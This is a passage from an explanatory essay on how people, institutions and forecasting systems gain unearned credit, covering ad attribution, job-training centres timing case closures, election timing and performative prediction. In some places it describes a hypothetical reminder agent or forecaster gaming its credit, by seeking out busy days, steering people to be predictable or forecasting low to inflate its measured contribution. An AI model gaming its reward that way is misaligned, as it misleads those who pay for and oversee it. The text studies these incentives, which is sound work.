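So the case depends on who was entitled to the last click. Even if the creators win, a shop will still pay a creator a full commission when a shopper follows the creator's link after deciding to buy.

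### How advertisers assign credit now

Last click is still the standard in affiliate marketing, according to the creators' complaint. Elsewhere, many advertisers have moved to *multi-touch attribution*, which divides the credit for a purchase among the ads that came before it. Simple versions give every ad an equal share or give recent ads more. Others use machine learning to set the shares from past records.

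Dividing credit among several ads does not by itself exclude outcomes that would have happened without them. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of almost 2,000 campaigns at Meta, in which sophisticated models without experimental data misestimated ads' effects by 488 to 948 per cent on average, depending on the model and outcome. Industry guidelines from 2024 strongly recommend randomised trials for measuring what ads contribute.

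Trials compare everyone who could have seen a campaign with a group who could not, so they estimate the effect of the whole campaign, often imprecisely. They can't show which ad persuaded which customer. Amazon's system therefore uses trials to correct its attribution models. In the paper's simplest example, last-touch attribution credits a campaign with 1,000 purchases and a trial estimates that it caused 900. Amazon can then multiply the last-touch figures for similar campaigns by 0.9.

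The full system combines several models. With two, the formula is

Purchases caused = β × last-touch credit + α × credit from a machine-learning model

Amazon chooses the β and α that make the formula best predict the results of its trials, then applies the same weights to individual ads. The paper illustrates this with β = 0.6, α = 0.4 and three customers who each bought something. All three saw a product ad last, and two had seen brand-awareness ads earlier. Last-touch attribution credits the product ads with all three purchases. The machine-learning model credits them with 2.1 and the awareness ads with 0.9. The combined credit for product ads is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 2.64, or 88 per cent of the total, and the awareness ads get the other 12 per cent.

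Amazon has hundreds of thousands of trials to learn from, covering most of its advertisers and types of campaign. The credit it assigns is therefore connected to what the ads contributed, unlike credit from last-touch attribution. But the paper reports no figures for how accurately the system predicts the results of new trials.

The system also shows advertisers credit as shares that add up to 100 per cent. An advertiser can use the shares to see which of two campaigns worked better, but not whether either was worth its cost. The shares would be the same whether product ads caused 88 purchases and awareness ads 12, or 880 and 120.

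Amazon also uses the credit to train the software that decides how to spend advertisers' money. The trials correct the average credit for a type of campaign, but an individual ad still gains credit by being the last one before a purchase. In the paper's illustration, that ad would get credit for at least 0.6 of a purchase that was going to happen anyway. Software trained on this credit could therefore still learn to favour people who are about to buy. New trials would eventually show that such campaigns caused fewer purchases than predicted. Amazon could then lower the weights, but the lower weights would also apply to similar campaigns whose ads worked as well as before.

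## Do people and institutions time their actions in the same way?

Governments that choose their own election dates are most like the shop's reminder agent. They can call a vote while the economy is strong, and there is some evidence that they do so when they expect it to weaken. Other people and institutions have gained unearned credit without predicting so far ahead. Job-training agencies in the United States waited to see which trainees found work before recording a result, and hospitals chose healthier patients. Chief executives earned more when oil prices or exchange rates moved in their company's favour, without having to do anything.

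### Job training and the closing date

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained poor Americans for work. The aim was to raise their long-term earnings, but the US Department of Labor could not measure this quickly, because it would have had to estimate what each trainee would have earned without training. An experiment that did this at 16 of the centres took seven years and cost over $21 million, according to *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003). The department used a simpler measure instead, the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their case. A centre that beat its standard for the year received a modest budget increase.

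The standard allowed for local unemployment and some characteristics of the trainees, so it was a rough estimate of the baseline, but selection was still possible. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees, Courty and Marschke found that between a quarter and a third already had a job when training began, and a large fraction of them had the same job when they left training.

Centres could also choose when to close a case. Under an earlier programme, some had kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the person, so the new rules required centres to close a case after 90 days without training. But people in these programmes often moved in and out of work, and 90 days was long enough for many of them to find a job.

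Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied how centres used this freedom. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the centre usually closed the case that day. Otherwise, it kept the case open until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke's chapter in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), puts the resulting employment rate at 58.3 per cent, compared with 47.0 per cent if centres had closed every case on the last day of training. So about one in five of the trainees who finished without a job counted as successes because the centre had waited.

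A centre could wait like this without a forecast, by watching until a job appeared, much as the priests of Murcia kept praying until it rained. Forecasting became useful when the department also rewarded higher wages. A centre could then gain by keeping a working trainee's case open in the hope of a pay rise, but it risked losing credit for the job, since about a quarter of trainees who had a job when their case closed were no longer in it three months later. When trainees moved to a second employer within the 90 days, centres were more likely to have closed the case during the first job if the second one paid less, which suggests they could partly tell whose wages would rise.

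### Saving failures for next year

Because centres waited, they ended each year with unemployed trainees whose cases they could close either that year or the next. Suppose the standard is 64 per cent, and a centre has closed 200 cases and has 20 unemployed trainees left. If the centre cares only about the reward, the number it should close this year depends on how many of the 200 had jobs.

| Closed cases with a job | Rate so far | Unemployed trainees to record this year | Final rate |
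|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75% | 20 | 68.2% |
| 134 | 67% | 9 | 64.1% |
| 120 | 60% | 20 | 54.5% |

A centre with 150 successes can record all 20 failures and still pass. With 134 successes, it can record at most 134/0.64 − 200 ≈ 9.4 failures and still pass, so it records nine and saves the other 11 for later. With 120, it cannot pass, so it records all 20 now and starts the next year with none left over.

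The real centres followed this pattern. Centres far above or far below their standard closed the cases of recently trained, unemployed people sooner than centres near it did. A trainee's needs don't depend on how close the centre is to its standard, so this is good evidence that the reward caused the difference in timing.

Changing a date on a form need not harm anyone. If it took no staff time, the department could simply mark the figures down. Courty and Marschke's chapter sets out the difference with a model of an agent that divides its effort among several tasks. Each unit of effort on a task adds m to the measured result and v to the true goal, and an amount of effort e costs ½ce². An agent that maximises the measured result minus the cost chooses

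e = m/c

but the true goal would be best served by

e = v/c

Looking for the best closing date has a positive m and a v of zero, so any effort spent on it is wasted.

Courty and Marschke found signs of such waste in data from the 16-centre experiment. Trainees' earnings rose less at the centres that did the most timing. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less from it. The comparison between centres is weak evidence, because there were few centres and those that did the most timing may have trained people badly for other reasons. The June results are harder to explain that way, since the end of a reporting year should make no difference to how much training helps.

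### How the department changed the rules

In 1990, the department stopped judging centres by results on the closing date and began tracking trainees for the three months after it, including how many weeks they worked and how much they earned. It also dropped its cost-per-job measure, which it thought had discouraged longer training.

In 1994, Courty and Marschke asked staff at the same 16 centres how they had responded. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered this part of the survey said that case managers now kept track of people until the three months were up. One centre called its former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others helped with childcare, transport or clothing, or pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. They all said that after that they offered no more help finding work and did not contact the person again. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs,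 but Courty and Marschke suspect that the new rules mainly made the centres focus on a date three months later.

From 2000, a new law extended the period to six months and added a comparison of each trainee's earnings before and after the programme. Even this comparison may overstate the programme's contribution, because people tend to enrol just after their earnings have dipped. Their earnings would probably have risen anyway, just as the Camden patients would have gone to hospital less often without their programme.

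The underlying problem was that centres always knew when the department would measure their performance. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring on a random date within a long period, much as tax authorities choose at random whom to audit. They also warn that a measure can stop working once rewards depend on it. Their later paper, *A General Test of Gaming*, uses this idea to detect the problem.

### Hospitals and the choice of patients

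In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses. Turning away patients with those risks would therefore improve the surgeon's published record.

In a 2003 study, David Dranove and others examined these "report cards" using national records of elderly heart patients. They found that after publication began, the patients who had surgery were less severely ill than those who had it before. Publication also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but it raised spending and harmed the sickest patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, according to Courty and Marschke's chapter in the book edited by Heckman and colleagues.

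The surgeons used a kind of forecast, a judgement of who was likely to survive, to decide whom to treat. No one had to wait for a favourable moment.

Choosing easy cases does not always do this much harm. In an earlier paper also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) found that job-training centres gained or lost little efficiency by favouring applicants who were likely to find work. If the people most likely to find work also benefit most from training, choosing them can be the best policy.

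The same paper found that the department's short-term measures were only weakly related, and sometimes negatively related, to the long-term benefits of training. This may be because good training persuades some people to go back to school, which lowers their earnings for a while. The weak relationship may also help explain why selection did little damage, since choosing people by a measure that has little to do with benefit will neither help nor hurt much on average.

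### Chief executives and luck

Company boards often tie a chief executive's pay to profits or the share price, both of which depend partly on events outside the company. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether boards exclude the effects of these events when setting pay in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001). They estimated how much of a company's performance came from luck, which they measured using oil prices, exchange rates and how its whole industry performed, and how pay responded to that part. Pay rose about as much for a dollar gained through luck as for any other dollar. Better-governed companies rewarded luck less, which suggests that some executives had too much influence over their own pay.

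Other economists have argued that a board may reward luck without mistaking it for skill. Paul Oyer, for example, argued in 2004 that when an industry does well, its executives can earn more elsewhere, so a company may have to pay more to keep them.

This explanation works less well if pay rises with good luck but doesn't fall with bad luck. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn reported in 2006 that executives lost 25 to 45 per cent less pay from bad luck than they gained from good luck. But *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (2020), by Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen, found no reliable difference between the two effects. Neither paper changes the finding that pay responds to luck.

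An executive who is paid for luck gets unearned credit just by holding the job, without forecasting anything or choosing when to act. The well-timed option awards that Yermack studied do involve a forecast.

Managers also have some control over when results appear. Courty and Marschke's chapter describes a 1985 study by Paul Healy, which found that managers whose bonuses depended on passing an annual income threshold moved reported income from one year to another. A 1998 study by Oyer found that companies' sales varied more at the end of their financial year, when many salespeople's bonuses are decided, than in the middle. Salespeople might be changing only when they report sales, or they might be working harder at some times of the year than at others.

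### Surfing and manipulation

Voters tend to reward governments for a strong economy, even though much of what happens to an economy is outside a government's control. In many parliamentary systems, the government can also influence the timing of elections. For most of the time since 1945, for example, a British prime minister could call an election at any point within a five-year limit.

Kayser (2005), in *Who Surfs, Who Manipulates?*, distinguishes two ways a government can benefit from a good economy at election time. It can *surf*, by waiting until the economy is doing well and then calling an election, or *manipulate*, by intervening to make the economy look good when an election is held. A government that surfs takes credit for an outcome it largely did not cause. One that manipulates has contributed to the outcome, though it may make conditions worse later.

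Kayser treats the choice of date as an optimal stopping problem. Calling an early election means giving up the rest of the current term, so the model predicts less surfing when holding office is worth more. It predicts more surfing when the maximum term is long and when the economy is volatile or doing well on its own. A strong or volatile economy also makes manipulation less likely. The model implies that governments should manipulate the economy less in countries with flexible election dates than in countries with fixed ones. Letting governments choose the date may therefore give them more unearned credit but reduce the damage they do to the economy in pursuit of votes.

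### Do leaders call elections before things get worse?

A surfing government only needs to know that conditions are good now. The political scientist Alastair Smith argues in *Election Timing in Majoritarian Parliaments* (2003) that leaders also look ahead. A popular leader who expects to govern well can wait, because voters will probably still approve in a year or two. One who expects trouble has more reason to call an election while the good results last.

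Margaret Thatcher was very popular after the Falklands War in 1982 but did not call an election until May 1983, a year before she had to. She wrote in her memoirs that inflation was expected to pick up in the second half of 1983, so the economy would look slightly better in a June election than in an autumn one. John Major, by contrast, wrote that he let his parliament run until 1997 because he knew the economy was improving and wanted voters to have time to notice. Both describe using a private forecast to choose a date, though politicians' memoirs are not the most reliable evidence of their motives.

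Smith tested the theory on British parliaments from 1945 to 1999, estimating the chance that a prime minister would announce an election on any given day. Popular governments were more likely to call one. After accounting for popularity, current growth, unemployment and inflation made no clear difference, but later changes in the economy did. An announcement was about three times as likely if unemployment was going to rise by one percentage point over the next six months, and about twice as likely if inflation was going to rise by one point over the next three months. The result for growth was weaker.

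These estimates cover thousands of days but only 13 election announcements. Smith also had no record of what the leaders expected, and used the economy's later performance in place of their forecasts. Governments might have caused the downturns by overheating the economy before the vote. Smith replies that if elections alone caused the downturns, it should not matter how surprising the election was, but the economy did worse after elections that came earlier than voters had reason to expect. This supports foresight as an explanation but does not rule out manipulation, since a government that has created a short boom can also foresee its end. Smith's theory allows for both foresight and manipulation.

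### Do voters see through it?

If voters understand why a leader has called an early election, they can discount the good results that prompted it, and the leader might gain nothing from the opportunistic timing.

In Smith's example, a competent government produces good results 70 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 30 per cent, and voters initially consider the two equally likely. Each good result multiplies the odds of competence by 7/3, so after one good result voters put the chance of competence at 70 per cent. If the government then calls an early election, and voters take this to mean that the next result will be bad, they multiply the odds by 3/7 and return to 50 per cent. After three good results, the chance of competence is 92.7 per cent, and an early election lowers it only to 84.5 per cent. Voters should therefore be much more suspicious of an early election after a brief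 success than after a long one.

In 1970, Britain's Labour government overtook the Conservatives in the polls for the first time in three years, called an election at once, and lost. Across the elections in Smith's data, the change in a government's support after the announcement depended on how early the election was compared with what voters could have expected from the government's recent popularity. The number of years left in the term had no clear effect. By Smith's measure, the 1970 election was the most sudden and the 1951 election the least. Allowing for the government's popularity when it made the announcement, the estimates imply that its share of the combined Labour and Conservative vote would be about 5 percentage points lower in an election as sudden as 1970's than in one like 1951's.

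Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. Leaders call early elections when their polls are unusually high, and some of those polls will be high by chance. In May 1983, Gallup put the Conservatives at 49 per cent, and they won 42.2 per cent of the vote in June. But another company's poll had put them at 46 per cent, and approval of the government's record fell by only one point over the same period. Smith acknowledges the problem, which is likely to be worse for early elections because a leader needs a bigger lead to risk one. Thirteen or 14 elections are too few to show how much of the fall was a reaction to the timing.

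Even if the fall is real, calling the election early could still have been the right decision. Suppose a government has 45 per cent support, drops to 42 per cent when it calls an early election, and would have dropped to 38 per cent by waiting. It is 4 points better off for having called the election early. Smith compares support before and after the announcement, but measuring the gain from timing requires comparing the result with what would have happened at a later election.

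In *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing*, Schleiter and Tavits (2016) tried to estimate how much governments gain at the polls from opportunistic timing, using 318 elections in 27 European countries from 1945 to 2013. They classified 44 as opportunistic, meaning that the government called them early to take advantage of good conditions. The prime minister's party won an average of 39 per cent of the vote in these elections, compared with 31 per cent in elections held on schedule. Three quarters of prime ministers kept their jobs after an opportunistic election, compared with about half after a scheduled one.

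Those averages exaggerate the benefit, because popular governments are the ones that call early elections. Schleiter and Tavits therefore estimated the benefit using how much power each country's constitution gives the prime minister to call an election, since this does not depend on the current government's popularity. The estimated gain was 11 points at first, but fell to about 5 when they also allowed for the decade, the state of the economy and the party's previous vote share. In Western Europe alone, it was between 2 and 2.25 points.

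Because these powers differ mainly between countries, other differences between countries could still affect the estimate. Schleiter and Tavits checked several, including the voting system and the number of parties, and the gain remained. Some of the gain may come from early elections catching the opposition unprepared, rather than from unearned credit for the economy.

In *Voter Reactions to Incumbent Opportunism*, Schleiter and Tavits (2018) ran experiments in four British surveys, each with about 1,700 to 2,100 people, to isolate voters' reaction to an election's timing itself. Participants read about a country that had come out of recession and was doing well. Some read that its government was holding an election on schedule, and others that it had called one early because the economy was strong. All participants then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the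 government, from 1 (much less likely) to 5 (much more likely).

In each of the first three surveys, the early election lowered the average answer by 0.21 points. The reaction was no weaker when participants imagined that their preferred party was in power. They reacted this way because they took the early election as a sign that the economy was about to get worse, as Smith's theory predicts, and because they thought it was unfair.

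Participants in the early-election groups were still, on average, more likely to support the government than to oppose it. The fourth survey also varied the state of the economy. When the economy was strong, an early election reduced support for the government by 0.16 points, but the government kept most of its advantage. When the economy was mixed, the drop was too small to distinguish from zero, but participants had no particular preference for the government to begin with, so it had little to gain from calling an early election.

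The experiments described an imaginary country, without rival candidates or a campaign. They also told participants that the government had called the election because of the strong economy, which real governments seldom admit. Real voters may therefore be less likely to notice the timing, although opposition parties have an incentive to point it out. Even when people noticed the timing, they discounted only part of the credit.

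## What if the forecast itself changes the outcome?

People often act on a forecast, and what they do can change the outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name in machine learning. Columbus's almanac, by contrast, had no effect on the moon, and a reminder agent that privately predicts busy days does not make them busy.

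If a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecaster may have caused part of what it seems only to have predicted. Publishing the forecast is then an action that contributes to the outcome, and that contribution can be good or bad.

### How a published forecast can come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Imagine a graph of the outcome against the published forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere. At that point, the forecast comes true even though people have reacted to it.

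Suppose a website publishes a forecast f of the share of a town's residents who will attend a festival, and the share who actually attend is, on average,

a + e × f

Here e measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. If e is 0.2, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises attendance by 2, perhaps because people like a crowd. To keep things simple, assume that publishing nothing has the same effect as publishing a forecast of zero, so a is the attendance without a forecast. The forecast comes true when f = a + e × f, which gives

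f = a / (1 − e)

Three quite different towns can have the same answer.

| Town | a | e | Forecast that comes true | Attendance due to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like crowds | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| People ignore the forecast | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| People avoid crowds | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The website can find this forecast without knowing a or e by publishing last year's attendance as each new forecast. In the first town, a forecast of 0.4 leads to attendance of 0.48, and publishing 0.48 leads to 0.496. The remaining error shrinks to a fifth each time. But if a is 1 and e is −1, a forecast of 0.2 leads to attendance of 0.8, and a forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.2. The website would then alternate between the two forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would come true.

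### Why accuracy cannot show what the forecaster caused

Once the website has settled on 0.5, its forecasts are equally accurate in all three towns, but they brought in a fifth of the visitors in the first town, brought in none in the second, and kept people away in the third. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can match outcomes closely even when its forecasts influence them, and questions whether such forecasts are worth having.

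The website could tell the three towns apart by varying the forecast at random. Suppose it shows a random half of residents a forecast of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, and residents don't tell each other which they saw. In the first town, attendance will average 48 per cent among those shown 0.4 and 52 per cent among those shown 0.6. It will average 50 per cent in both groups in the second town, and 52 and 48 per cent respectively in the third. The website would need about 1,250 residents in each group for a difference of 4 percentage points to reach two standard errors.

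Past records are often less informative. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, researchers can recover a forecast's effect from records if the forecaster saved its forecasts and randomised them appropriately. They lose that guarantee if the forecast was a smooth, fixed function of the known facts. Residents with the same facts then always saw the same forecast, so researchers may not be able to tell from the records whether residents attended the festival because of the facts or the forecast.

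### Learning and steering

Perdomo and colleagues describe the general problem with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. Write Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data from a distribution D. A model can then be good in two senses:

- It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on the data that it produces. Retraining on those data would return the same model.
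- It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible Risk(θ, D(θ)), when each model is judged on the data that it produces itself.

Retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is well-behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is harder to check than stability because it requires knowing what would have happened under all the other models, while stability can be checked with data from only one.

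A stable forecast is not always optimal. Suppose the share of residents attending is 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is the forecast, and the penalty for each resident is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the resident attends and 0 otherwise. The stable forecast is 0.75, with an average penalty of 0.188. If the website publishes 0.83 instead, attendance rises to only 0.77, so the forecast is too high. But the average penalty falls to 0.183 because residents are slightly more predictable.

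The website gains more from exaggerating when attendance responds more strongly to the forecast. If attendance is 0.2 + 0.6f, the stable forecast is 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25. Publishing a forecast of 1 raises attendance to 0.8, and publishing 0 lowers it to 0.2. Either forecast reduces the penalty to 0.20. The stable forecast is therefore the worst one the website could publish, and repeated retraining would lead to it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable forecast can be the worst one even under the conditions that make retraining converge.

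Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the risk of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model in use now:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's error on current data, which a forecaster reduces by *learning*. The second is the change in that error when people respond to the new model, which a forecaster reduces by *steering* them. In the last example, switching from a forecast of 0.5 to a forecast of 1 gives an error of 0.50 + (0.20 − 0.50) = 0.20. The new forecast fits current behaviour badly, but people's behaviour then changes enough to make it more accurate than the old one. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to make people predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

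How much it can do this depends on its *performative power*. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as

P = the maximum, over actions f, of the average over participants u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here z(u) is the data for participant u as things stand, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. These are potential outcomes, so power is a kind of treatment effect. It measures how far a firm could move people, whatever the direction and whether or not they benefit. In the town where attendance is 0.2 + 0.6f, a website now publishing 0.5 could move attendance by up to 0.3 in either direction. If a higher forecast makes no one less likely to attend, the website's power is 0.3. In a town that ignores the forecast, the website's power is zero.

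Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's gain from steering, beyond what it could achieve by learning, is at most a constant times its power. In their simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, and the ability to personalise predictions adds to it. Two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. An investigator can find a lower limit on a real firm's power by measuring the effect of any one action, such as moving a video higher in a list of recommendations.

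### Three parts of an outcome

Many agents both publish a forecast and do something else to influence the outcome. Suppose the festival's organisers hire an agent that publishes an attendance forecast of 0.5 and also sends every resident a reminder.

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Forecast of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The final attendance rate was 0.53. It would have been 0.40 without the agent, the forecast added 0.10, and the reminder added another 0.03. Under attribution, the agent would get credit for all 0.53. If the organisers instead used the agent's forecast as the baseline, they would credit it with only 0.03. They would get the same answer by withholding reminders at random, because everyone in the comparison would already have seen the forecast. To find the full contribution of 0.13, they would also need to measure attendance among people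 who saw neither the forecast nor the reminder.

The forecast and the reminder together add 0.13 in either order, but how much each adds depends on which comes first. If the reminder comes first, it adds 0.06 and the forecast adds 0.07. Shapley values would average each one's contribution over the two orders, as they do for the combined actions of a learning program.

Using an agent's own forecast as the baseline also gives it a reason to forecast low. If the organisers pay for attendance above the forecast, and the reminder still adds 0.03, an agent that publishes 0.2 instead of 0.5 will lower attendance from 0.53 to 0.47 but raise its credit from 0.03 to 0.27.

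### Warnings that work look like false alarms

A *self-fulfilling* forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely. The bank's prediction of default is self-fulfilling if the higher interest rate pushes the borrower into default. The bank may then take the default as proof of good judgement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never give a reason to change it. A *self-negating* forecast makes the outcome it predicts less likely. For example, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may switch to that road and fill it.

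A warning is usually meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a system flags 100 students who each have a 60 per cent chance of dropping out, and extra help from their schools lowers that to 30 per cent. On average, 30 drop out instead of 60. The warnings have helped keep 30 students in school, but because 70 of the flagged students stay, most of the warnings look like false alarms. If the schools had ignored the warnings, 60 students would have dropped out and the system would have looked much more accurate.

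Judging warnings by whether they come true therefore denies earned credit to a forecaster that helps prevent a bad outcome, while a forecaster whose warnings change nothing keeps its reputation.

Retraining can make this worse. A model retrained on last year's results would predict a 30 per cent risk for students like these. If schools help only students with a predicted risk above 50 per cent, they will stop helping these students, the dropout rate will return to 60 per cent, and the next model will flag the same kind of student again. No forecast of the final dropout rate can come true here, because any forecast above the cut-off leads to a rate of 30 per cent and any forecast below it leads to 60. The 1954 result does not apply, because the outcome jumps at the cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common wherever people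 act on a prediction only when it passes a threshold.

The schools could avoid the cycle by forecasting the baseline outcome, which is each student's risk *without* help. That forecast stays at 60 per cent however well the help works. But once the schools help every flagged student, they can't check the forecast, because they no longer collect data on how flagged students do without help.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

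The state of Wisconsin ran a warning system of this kind from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each student to predict the chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the risk of not doing so as low, moderate or high. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

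The system ranked students well. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. But these figures can't show whether the labels helped anyone. If the labels did help, they would have narrowed the gap between the groups and made the system look less accurate.

To estimate the effect of the labels, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system gave a student a high-risk label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Students just above and just below that line were very similar, but only those below it got the label. A sudden change in graduation rates at that line would be a sign that the label had an effect.

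| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95 per cent confidence interval | Students near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. Although the study began with a very large number of students, few were close enough to a cut-off to help answer this question.

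The estimates also apply only to students near the cut-offs. The label may have helped students far below a cut-off more, or less. The estimates compare one label with another, so they don't measure the effect of the system as a whole. If schools had a fixed amount of help to give, any gain for students just below a cut-off may have come partly from giving less help to those just above it.

The predicted chances of graduating were consistently too low, probably mainly because the model underestimated students' chances to begin with. Effective warnings would also make the predictions too low, but the errors were too large for that to be the main reason. Among white students with a predicted chance of about 35 per cent, for example, around 80 per cent graduated. Even the top of the confidence interval for the high-risk label's effect, 11.6 points, is only about a quarter of that gap, though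 the label could have had a larger effect on these students than on those near the cut-off.

About two thirds of districts regularly used the system, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that nobody systematically recorded what help students received as a result of its warnings. Researchers therefore can't separate the effect of the label itself, such as lower teacher expectations, from the effect of any tutoring or counselling that followed.

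Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the schools needed individual predictions. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that choosing students by the features of their schools and districts would have raised graduation rates at least as much as choosing them by individual predictions, across the range of effects they estimated for the help students received. An earlier trial in three other Midwestern states supports their doubt. It randomly assigned 73 schools to use a warning system or not. After a year, it found slightly less chronic absence in the schools using the system, but no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

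### Learning from people the forecast has changed

Anyone who retrains a forecaster on people's responses to its forecasts also needs to know how far to trust its estimates. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for these estimates. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended the method in a paper with the same main title and tested it on a simulated loan market, where higher interest rates drive away the safer borrowers.

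In the simulation, a lender fitted a model once, on the initial data, and calculated a standard 95 per cent confidence interval. The interval contained the stable value 82 per cent of the time when borrowers responded mildly and 4 per cent of the time when they responded strongly. It was a good interval for the best model on the initial data, but the lender's decisions then changed the data.

Retraining brings the lender closer to the stable value but creates another problem, because an error in one round affects the data for the next. In the festival model, publishing a forecast that is 10 points too high raises the next attendance figure by 2 points. If sampling error adds a variance of s² in each round, the total variance settles at

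s² / (1 − e²)

With e = 0.2, that is 4 per cent more than s². With e = 0.57, about the strength of the response in the harder simulation, it is nearly 50 per cent more. After 20 rounds, intervals that ignored these inherited errors contained their target value 89 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the new method.

The correction requires an estimate of how strongly people respond to the forecast. If the forecaster doesn't have one, both papers propose trying slightly different versions of the model on different groups. Li and colleagues compare this to charging slightly different prices in different local markets. Showing festival-goers forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 uses the same idea.

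Gao and colleagues also tested an AI system that helps produce its own training data. A small language model could answer a question in a fast or a slow mode, and a program called a router chose the mode for each of five attempts. The mode that produced the best answer became the router's next training example. A mode that the router chooses more often has more chances to produce the best answer. If the modes were equally good and the router chose the slow one 60 per cent of the time, the slow mode would also produce the best answer 60 per cent of the time, which would seem to confirm that it was the better choice.

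In the experiment, the slow mode really was better, especially at mathematics, and examples carried more weight when the winning mode had a clear advantage. The router started with an even split and settled on the slow mode for 53 per cent of attempts. The average score, which combined correctness with a small penalty for longer answers, rose from 0.483 to 0.500. The feedback was weak, so correcting for inherited errors made almost no difference.

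In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study whether a model trained on people who have responded to its predictions will work for anyone else. They prove limits on how much worse it can do for other people, and these limits get looser as more people respond, so a forecaster learns less reliably from people the more it changes them.

They illustrate this with German employment records. A job centre predicts who will stay unemployed and sends those people for training. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded characteristic two weeks later. The researchers calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model retrained on these people would have an average error on the original population at most 0.30 higher than on its training data. Predicting a 50 per cent chance for everyone would give an average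 error of 0.69 on the same scale. The changes in those 1,816 people account for 0.29 of the 0.30, and the limited sample size accounts for the other 0.01.

Records of past predictions are usually unavailable, so the calculation treats all 1,816 changes as responses to predictions. Some of these people would surely have found work or changed their circumstances anyway. A job centre that claimed credit for all the changes would make the same mistake as the islanders in Jamaica.

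In a second illustration, the researchers simulated sending between 1 and 50 per cent of 41,585 newly unemployed people for training, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They assumed that everyone trained found a job. The model's predictions became less reliable as the centre trained more people, because it was learning from a group in which the people most at risk now had jobs. Real training is less effective, so the simulation shows the direction of the trade-off but not its likely size.

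The worst case in the theory combines both kinds of feedback. A navigation company might test an app on drivers in San Francisco who follow its predictions and make them come true, then release it across the whole Bay Area, where drivers act against the predictions and make them false. More retraining on the test drivers would fit the model more closely to the wrong behaviour. Rodemann and colleagues instead recommend releasing the original model, trained before anyone had responded to it, and using the later test data to estimate how many people will respond.

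## Which payment rules remove the incentive?

Subtracting a good estimate of the baseline outcome from the credit would remove the reminder agent's reason to seek out busy days. In Wang and colleagues' hospital model, whether this works depends on how the payer adds up the results and on whether the agent knows more about the baseline than the payer does.

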